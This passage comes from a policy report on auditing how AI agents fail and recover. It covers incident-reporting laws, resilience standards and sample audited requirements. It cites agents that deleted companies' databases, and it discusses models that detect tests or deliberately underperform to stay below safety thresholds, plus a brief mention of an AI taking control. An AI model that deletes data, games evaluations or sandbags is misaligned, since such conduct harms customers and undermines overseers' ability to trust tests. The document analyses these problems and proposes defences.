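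New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the final version adopts California's definition of an incident. An earlier version tied incidents to harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a much shorter deadline than California's.

Neither the Replit deletion nor the loss of PocketOS's database would meet either state's definition. Nobody was injured and neither loss came near $1 billion, but both incidents revealed flaws in permissions and recovery that other companies could have checked for.

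### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Under MEASURE 2.6, organizations should have evidence that a system is safe and that "it can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits", as quoted by The Art of Service. This is closer to a test of graceful failure than anything in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. But the framework is voluntary and has no pass mark, so each organization decides what failing safely means.

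NIST's 2026 drafts describe how to evaluate AI systems but don't specify what results to require. Pan and colleagues describe one of them, TEVV-Athlon, as a method with four stages: state the objectives, build evaluations for the context, apply the measurements and question the evidence. Another draft, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. An evaluator could use either draft to plan a fault-injection test, but neither requires a company to run one.

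Amazon's guidance for agents is more specific. It recommends the monthly fault-injection tests described earlier and automatically blocking any release that fails them. It also recommends quarterly "game days", on which operations staff cause failures in a realistic environment to practise their response. A company that followed this advice would have much of the evidence an outsider might want, although it has no duty to show that evidence to anyone.

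### Rules that test failure directly

Industrial engineers have long set numerical limits on how often a safety device may fail. The main standard, IEC 61508, covers electronic safety functions, such as a control that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers analyse the hazard, work out how much the control must reduce the risk, and assign it one of four safety integrity levels. For a control that rarely has to act, each level limits the average chance that it fails when needed.

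| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean tests that would support the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | About 30 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three and isn't part of the standard. Failure-free tests alone aren't enough to claim a level, because IEC 61508 also has requirements for how engineers design and check the control. Tests that all resemble one another might never reveal a design flaw. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in safety software at level 2 or above.

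For AI agents, it is more useful to set a maximum failure rate for the safeguard than for the whole system. Nobody can show by testing that an agent will make a ruinous payment less than once in a billion tasks. But if separate software caps each payment, an evaluator could test the cap by trying to exceed it 300 times. These numbers apply only to accidental faults, because an attacker who found one way around the cap could use it every time.

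IEC 61508 is a standard, so it binds a company only where a law, regulator or contract requires it. Banks, insurers, payment firms and other financial firms in the EU, by contrast, have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since 17 January 2025. DORA generally requires them to test, at least once a year, their plans for continuing and restoring service. For most firms, these tests must include switching to backup systems. Supervisors also select some firms that must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years, and they review the findings. A bank that used an AI agent in a critical function would have to include it in this testing, whether or not the agent was high-risk under the AI Act.

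The UK's financial regulators base their rules on disruption on the harm it does to customers. Banks, insurers and certain other firms must identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption that is tolerable and must include a length of time. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. They test this, record the results in a self-assessment that the board approves, and give the self-assessment to the regulators on request.

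Suppose a bank uses an agent to process payments and sets a tolerance of 24 hours for disruptions. It could test recovery by switching the agent off and seeing whether staff can resume payments within that time. But an agent that sent payments on time to the wrong people could stay within the 24 hours, so the bank would also need a limit on wrong payments. Because firms set their own tolerances, a firm could also make the test easier to pass by choosing a lenient one.

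### Plans, reports and results

The table lists the main demand of each rule that bears on graceful failure.

| Rule | Main demand | Who sees the evidence | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Safe design | Usually the provider; authorities can ask | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report after harm | National authority or AI Office | Formally, but probably without effect |
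| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Report after harm | AI Office | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Plan before release, report after harm | AI Office | Yes, for signatories |
| California's SB 53 | Published plan, report after a critical safety incident | Public and state | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published plan, report after a critical safety incident | Public and state | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| NIST framework | Evidence of safe failure, with no set limit | Whoever the company chooses | Voluntary |
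| AWS guidance | Test result against the company's own criteria | The company | Voluntary |
| IEC 61508 | Failure rate below a limit, plus design evidence | Assessor, customer or regulator | Where a law or contract calls for it |
| DORA | Regular tests of recovery | Financial supervisor | Yes |
| UK impact tolerances | Service kept within a stated limit | Board, and regulators on request | Yes |

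None of the AI laws sets a numerical limit on a system's failures. They set firm deadlines for reporting harm to a government, but not for stopping it. A developer that took 30 days to roll back a dangerous update could still meet California's reporting deadline by filing on day 14.

One reasonable defence of this approach is that a legal limit on recovery time or the extent of a failure's effects needs an agreed way to measure it. The EU postponed even its general design duties because standards were late. Financial regulators avoided part of this problem by letting firms set their own limits and then holding them to those limits.

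### Why incident reports don't give rates

Incident reports can reveal causes that no test anticipated but, like the public databases described earlier, they can't give failure rates without usage figures. The number of reports depends on three things:

reported incidents = failure rate × exposure × share of incidents reported

Exposure is the amount of use, such as the number of tasks. Suppose two developers each have six incidents in a year and report all of them. If the first one's system handled 3 million tasks and the second one's handled 300 million, the first system failed 100 times as often per task. Changes in incident counts over time can also mislead. If reports double while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third.

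The reporting rules described above don't fill this gap. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the EU code lists the timeline, harm, affected parties, chain of events, root cause and corrective actions. Neither list includes the number of tasks or users. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission how many incidents they had, the Commission would still need usage figures to compare the two companies.

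The share of incidents that companies report is also unknown. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer with weak monitoring and few complaints could therefore file no reports and look safer than a careful competitor. Legal thresholds skew the reports further by excluding most minor failures. A company that stops its failures early may also file nothing, so the authorities couldn't distinguish it from one that never noticed its failures.

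Even the number of incidents is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If one bad update harms 500 customers, the answer changes the incident rate by a factor of 500. It also changes how precisely the rate can be estimated. Six independent incidents in 3 million tasks would give a rate of 2 per million, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 4.4. If a single bug caused all six, they are closer to one observation than to six, and that interval is much too narrow.

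Pan and colleagues use incident narratives to classify causes but choose not to calculate rates from them. They suggest measuring exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls, depending on the system. The choice of unit can change which system looks safer. If two agents each have 10 incidents in a million tasks, but one makes 5 tool calls per task and the other makes 20, the second has a quarter as many incidents per call, even though both have the same rate per task.

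## Which measures could become audited requirements

Incident reports can't show how often a system fails, so a regulator, insurer or customer who wants to limit failures has to require something that an outsider can test. A measure should meet seven conditions before anyone makes it a requirement:

1. The failure is defined clearly enough that two people reading the same record would agree on whether it happened.
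2. A second auditor could repeat the procedure and get about the same result.
3. An outsider can obtain the evidence without taking the company's word for it.
4. The threshold follows from the harm it is meant to prevent.
5. The test has enough trials to support the claim.
6. A company can't easily pass without becoming safer.
7. The rule states when the evidence expires.

AI incidents often fail the first condition. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database counts events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, that is an incident only under the AI Incident Database's definition.

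*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting the questions, metrics and success criteria before anyone sees the results. An auditor who chose the success criteria afterwards could pass almost any system.

The same paper describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor has to trust the company. Today's best audits reach only the first level, which relies heavily on information from the company. Only the fourth could rule out significant deception, and the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. A requirement is therefore much easier to enforce if auditors can produce the evidence themselves, for example by trying to delete something.

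Simple arithmetic can often set a threshold. If a shop's pricing agent damages 40 records a minute and staff can correct 200 by hand in a morning, the shop has five minutes to stop the agent after the first wrong price. If the agent worked as fast as the script that deleted 48,000 files, the shop would have less than half a second, so it would need a limit on deletions rather than a faster operator.

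The number of trials can mislead when failures cluster. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 cases of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests in California. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, almost two standard errors from no change. After accounting for how unevenly the events occurred, the fall was only 1.3 standard errors from no change, too little to count as evidence of improvement.

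Any metric that becomes a target risks being gamed, a problem known as Goodhart's law, but a metric can also improve misleadingly when nobody is cheating. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as startup investors. The founders were alike except for their gender, origin and university, and the models chose which ones to fund and how much to give them. Among funded founders, the advantage of elite graduates fell from €30,435 to €9,403 with DeepSeek's newer model, but the gap in who got funded at all grew from 0.07 to 0.33. An audit of the amounts alone would have recorded an improvement.

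### When evidence expires

New York City requires employers to commission an independent bias audit of AI hiring tools, and each audit is valid for up to a year. Facchini tested whether a year is reasonable by repeating the investment experiment over 13 months. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and one was no longer available through the same service. The fourth was still available under the same name but showed a different pattern of bias. It still favoured elite graduates, but by about four fifths as much as before.

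That evidence covers one task and one surviving model, and some of the change may be ordinary variation between runs. The evidence on notice is more worrying for auditors. Providers promised between zero and six months' warning before retiring a model. In the two cases that Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral gave three months instead of six, although OpenAI's policy allows exceptions for safety and compliance. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, so a company could be running an agent on a new model without having changed anything itself. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but the model's replies don't show it.

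Evidence should therefore expire when something relevant changes, with a fixed date only as a backstop. Facchini recommends recording which model answered each request and starting a new audit after a retirement notice or redirect. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. They would review slow-changing things such as governance once or twice a year and monitor fast-changing behaviour continuously. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count.

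Whether a measure could become an audited requirement depends partly on whether its evidence is about the model or about a control outside it. A database that blocks deletions of more than 100 records will still block them after the model is replaced, but if the only protection is that the model usually asks before deleting, every new model needs a new test. Requirements for controls outside the model are therefore easier to keep current.

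### Seven candidates

The table shows how well the main measures meet the seven conditions when a company runs an agent on another firm's model. The entries are judgements, and "partly" covers a wide range.

| Candidate | Failure defined | Repeatable | Evidence available | Threshold justified | Enough trials | Hard to game | Clear expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity grades with exposure data | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
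| Cost-weighted scores | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tail-risk thresholds | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fault-injection tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Demonstrated stop times | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Demonstrated recovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Live drills | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |

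Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, need a separate verdict because they control different things.

| Candidate | Company deploying an agent | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated stop times | Enforceable now | Enforceable now, for models it hosts |
| Demonstrated recovery | Enforceable now | Enforceable now, for models it hosts |
| Live drills | Suitable for disclosure | Holding one is enforceable now; the times are suitable for disclosure |
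| Severity grades with exposure data | Suitable for disclosure | Suitable for disclosure |
| Fault-injection tests | Suitable for disclosure | Suitable for disclosure |
| Cost-weighted scores | Suitable for disclosure | Not yet ready |
| Tail-risk thresholds | Not yet ready | Not yet ready |

"Enforceable now" means that an auditor could check the requirement with existing methods. As the last section showed, current AI laws don't demand it.

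Stop times and recovery are the measures best suited to becoming audited requirements, because the auditor can order a stop or a restoration, time it and check the result in the system's own records. A single full restoration can't establish a success rate, but it can show that the backup exists and works at full size, and that the people on duty have the right passwords.

Severity grades are worth publishing alongside the number of tasks, but a limit on severe failures, such as two per million tasks, would currently reward companies for grading leniently or not looking very hard for failures. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard way to classify AI incidents and no widely used system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries have.

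Fault-injection results depend too much on which faults are injected. The two experiments compared earlier gave robustness scores of 0.40 and close to 1, so a pass mark of 0.9 would mean little unless the rule also fixed which faults to inject, how often and for how long. Silent faults are also hard to judge, because He and colleagues found that agents acting on false information had often seen no evidence of the fault, and so could not have ignored it. A regulator could still ban a specific outcome, such as paying a customer twice when the payment tool times out.

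Whoever chooses the weights in a cost-weighted score can determine which system ranks highest, so a deploying company should also publish the underlying counts. A single set of weights wouldn't mean much for a frontier developer, whose customers use the same model for everything from homework to surgery.

Tail-risk thresholds are the least ready to become audited requirements, because a single run can determine the measured risk and a company can lower it by adding easy tasks. A cap on losses is a better requirement, since an auditor can test it directly by trying to make the system exceed it.

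Passing one live drill is weak evidence of reliability, because it takes 59 passes in a row to support a 95% success rate. But an outsider can easily verify that a developer held an unannounced drill and how long each step took. Requiring such drills makes more sense for a few large developers than for every company that uses an agent.

### Developers and deployers

In the PocketOS deletion, the model's developer couldn't have narrowed the access token, and PocketOS couldn't have retrained the model. Each company should have to prove only that the safeguards it controls work. A deploying company should answer for credentials, permissions, limits, logs and backups. A frontier developer should show that it can restrict a model or return to an earlier version, and use server records to show when the last user stopped using the faulty one.

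A required stop time or rollback limit works only while the developer hosts the model. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so any requirement for open-weight models has to come before release. Hosted models can also do harm before they have customers, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a developer's internal use.

The same paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level of assurance and $1 million or more at the second. A frontier developer can afford that, but a shop whose agent saves $5 per refund would have to process 60,000 refunds to cover a $300,000 audit.

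Requirements for small deployers therefore have to rely mostly on scripts that they run themselves and an auditor spot-checks. The hosting service could do some of the work once for all its customers. If it proved that its deletion limit holds, thousands of customers could use that evidence, and each would only have to show which credentials its own agent can reach.

The strictness of a requirement should also depend on how freely the agent acts. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. They suggest that organizations set minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a pilot into production. This seems sensible as an internal rule, but a legal requirement would have the same problems as their safety score, which hardly distinguishes an agent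 that loses $1,000 from one that loses $500,000.

Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's pay must never depend on the audit's result, but that this rule is not enough because the auditor may still hope for repeat business. They note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries.

### A sample requirement

Here is a draft for an agent that can delete customer data, written for a mid-sized shop.

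| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rule | Software outside the agent must prevent it from deleting more than 100 customer records an hour unless a named employee approves. The company must be able to stop the agent within one minute and restore deleted records within four hours. |
| Evidence | A list of every credential the agent can read and what each one can delete. In a full copy of the system, 300 attempts by an auditor to exceed the limit, at least 50 by each of six routes, and 60 timed stops. One restoration of a full-sized backup to an empty system, after other users have made changes. |
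| Pass condition | No attempt deletes more than 100 records without approval. After each stop, no record changes later than one minute and no process is still running. The restoration meets its limit, and the later changes survive. |
| Retest trigger | The attempts: before any change of model, instructions, tools or permissions, including a change by the model's provider. The stops and the restoration: after any change to credentials, database or backups, and every six months. All evidence lapses after a real deletion above the limit. |

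The limit of 100 is based on what people could repair without a backup. If one employee can re-enter 25 customers an hour from old invoices, 100 customers take four hours, which is also the time limit for a restoration. The one-minute stop protects against slow damage, such as wrong edits at 40 a minute. It would be nearly useless against a fast script, so the cap has to be in separate software.

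The six routes might be the agent's normal tool, a script it writes, several calls at once, a deletion that triggers others, a credential left in a file, and a request to another service. If all 300 attempts fail, the overall success rate for attempts like these is probably below 1%. But 50 failed attempts by one route show only that the success rate for that route is probably below about 6%. Neither figure applies to deliberate attacks.

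Checking the pass conditions requires records as well as results. Pan and colleagues want an agent's log to connect each task and system configuration to the tools used, the permissions checked, the human interventions, the outside effects and the recovery. An auditor could use such a log to confirm that the live system has the same settings as the tested copy.

### Keeping to the words

A company could meet every line of this draft and leave its customers little safer.

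- The agent deletes 100 records an hour from Friday at 20:00 to Monday at 08:00. That is 6,000 records with no breach.
- The company runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own allowance, and can lose 1,000 records an hour.
- The agent blanks every customer's phone number. It has deleted no records.
- The named employee approves 300 requests a day without reading them.
- The test copy has narrower credentials than the live system.

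Better wording would close most of these gaps. The limit could apply to the number of customers who lose any information, counted across all agents, and only a person could reset the count. The auditor could inspect the live credentials instead of a list. To test the approvals, the auditor could plant a few absurd requests among the real ones and count how many the employee refuses.

Longer rules produce new loopholes, though, and a company that reads the rule closely will usually find one before the regulator does. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and widen their inquiry, because a narrow scope lets companies technically meet a commitment without fulfilling its purpose. That freedom also makes audit results harder to compare. For a rule like this one, it seems worth fixing the minimum tests and leaving perhaps a fifth of the auditor's time free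 to investigate whatever looks suspicious.

Leaks of private data need a different kind of rule, because restoring a backup can't undo them. An agent could pass the whole test and then email every customer's address to a stranger.

### Resilience or prevention

The same problem, on a much larger scale, divides people who work on AI risk. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences, of which aligning the models is only one. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central.

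Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued for resilience at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They define it as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, and apply it to society more than to any one company. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping schools, hospitals and power grid operators find security flaws in their own systems.

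They argue against relying on restrictions because these depend on a single chokepoint. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions delay the spread of a dangerous capability only briefly and require increasingly intrusive controls. If a technical advance made powerful models cheap to train, a society that had relied only on restrictions would suffer more. They think governments neglect resilience because it requires many agencies and institutions to cooperate, whereas an executive can restrict a few companies on its own.

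The strongest reply concerns harms that would leave nobody alive to recover. An essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Its author wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI and thinks other measures can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

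A simple formula shows what each side has right:

expected harm = how often a failure happens × harm that remains after recovery

When a failure is reversible, halving either its frequency or the harm it does before recovery halves the expected harm. Recovery is often easier to improve and check than frequency. When a failure is irreversible, only reducing its frequency helps. The agent that emails addresses fails irreversibly, as would an AI system that permanently took control from people.

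Audits can't show that catastrophes are rare enough, because that would take billions of trials without one, and nobody could learn from a trial that failed. That assurance has to come from limiting what a system can access or is capable of, or from preventing anyone from building it.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely such cases are. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects AI to start improving itself and become so capable that arguments about its limits are irrelevant. If so, a defence designed for today's models might not work for long. Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improvement seriously, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change.

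Requirements for stopping and recovery are worth having on either view, since they are cheap and reduce ordinary harm. Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing among the policies that both camps support. But good recovery results shouldn't count in favour of releasing a model whose worst failure would be irreversible. Likewise, a deployed agent should need approval for irreversible actions, however good the backups are, and that restriction should be tested.

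### If systems behave differently when tested

A model might recognize a test and behave better than usual, or a developer might train it on the test questions. Brundage and colleagues say that behaviours such as overfitting to known tests, or deliberately underperforming to stay below a safety threshold, can invalidate an evaluation. They recommend private test sets, test environments that the company can't observe, and marked data that would later show whether a model had trained on the questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest generating new versions of each test, with renamed fields and different faults, so that a memorized answer doesn't help.

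A system can also perform worse in use than in testing even if nobody gamed the test. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the medical-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

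Both problems are serious for measures of the model's own behaviour, such as how often it reports a failure honestly. Private tests reduce the problems but don't eliminate them, so an auditor should also compare the test results with a sample of live records. The deletion cap in the example requirement is less vulnerable because the auditor can test it without the model's cooperation, by using the agent's credentials to send the deletion commands directly. If the cap holds, it makes little difference whether the model would have behaved well.

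A capable model could still find a route the auditor didn't think of, so the list of credentials matters at least as much as the 300 attempts.

### If recovery makes companies careless

A company with good backups may give its agent more to do, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a month, 1% of them fail, and each failure costs $1,000, for a monthly loss of $10,000. Better recovery then undoes 90% of the damage, so each failure costs $100. If the company responds by giving the agent 20,000 tasks a month, it will have 200 failures and lose $20,000, twice as much as before.

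That may be a reasonable choice, since the agent does 20 times as much work and loses a tenth as much per task. Irreversible failures are the real concern, because improved recovery does not help the customers they harm. If one task in 10,000 exposes a customer's private data, the company used to average one leak every ten months and now averages two a month.

Rabanser and colleagues warn that people could justify premature deployment by treating reliability scores as sufficient when they are only necessary. An operator can guard against this by granting permission separately for each kind of action. Evidence that staff can restore deleted records would justify letting the agent delete records, up to the limit, and nothing else. Sending data outside the company would need a separate test and approval.

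Fast recovery can also hide that an agent is getting worse, because failures that someone repairs in two minutes rarely reach a manager. The company should still count these failures and record how severe each would have been if recovery had failed. If those counts rise while actual losses stay flat, recovery is compensating for a worsening agent.
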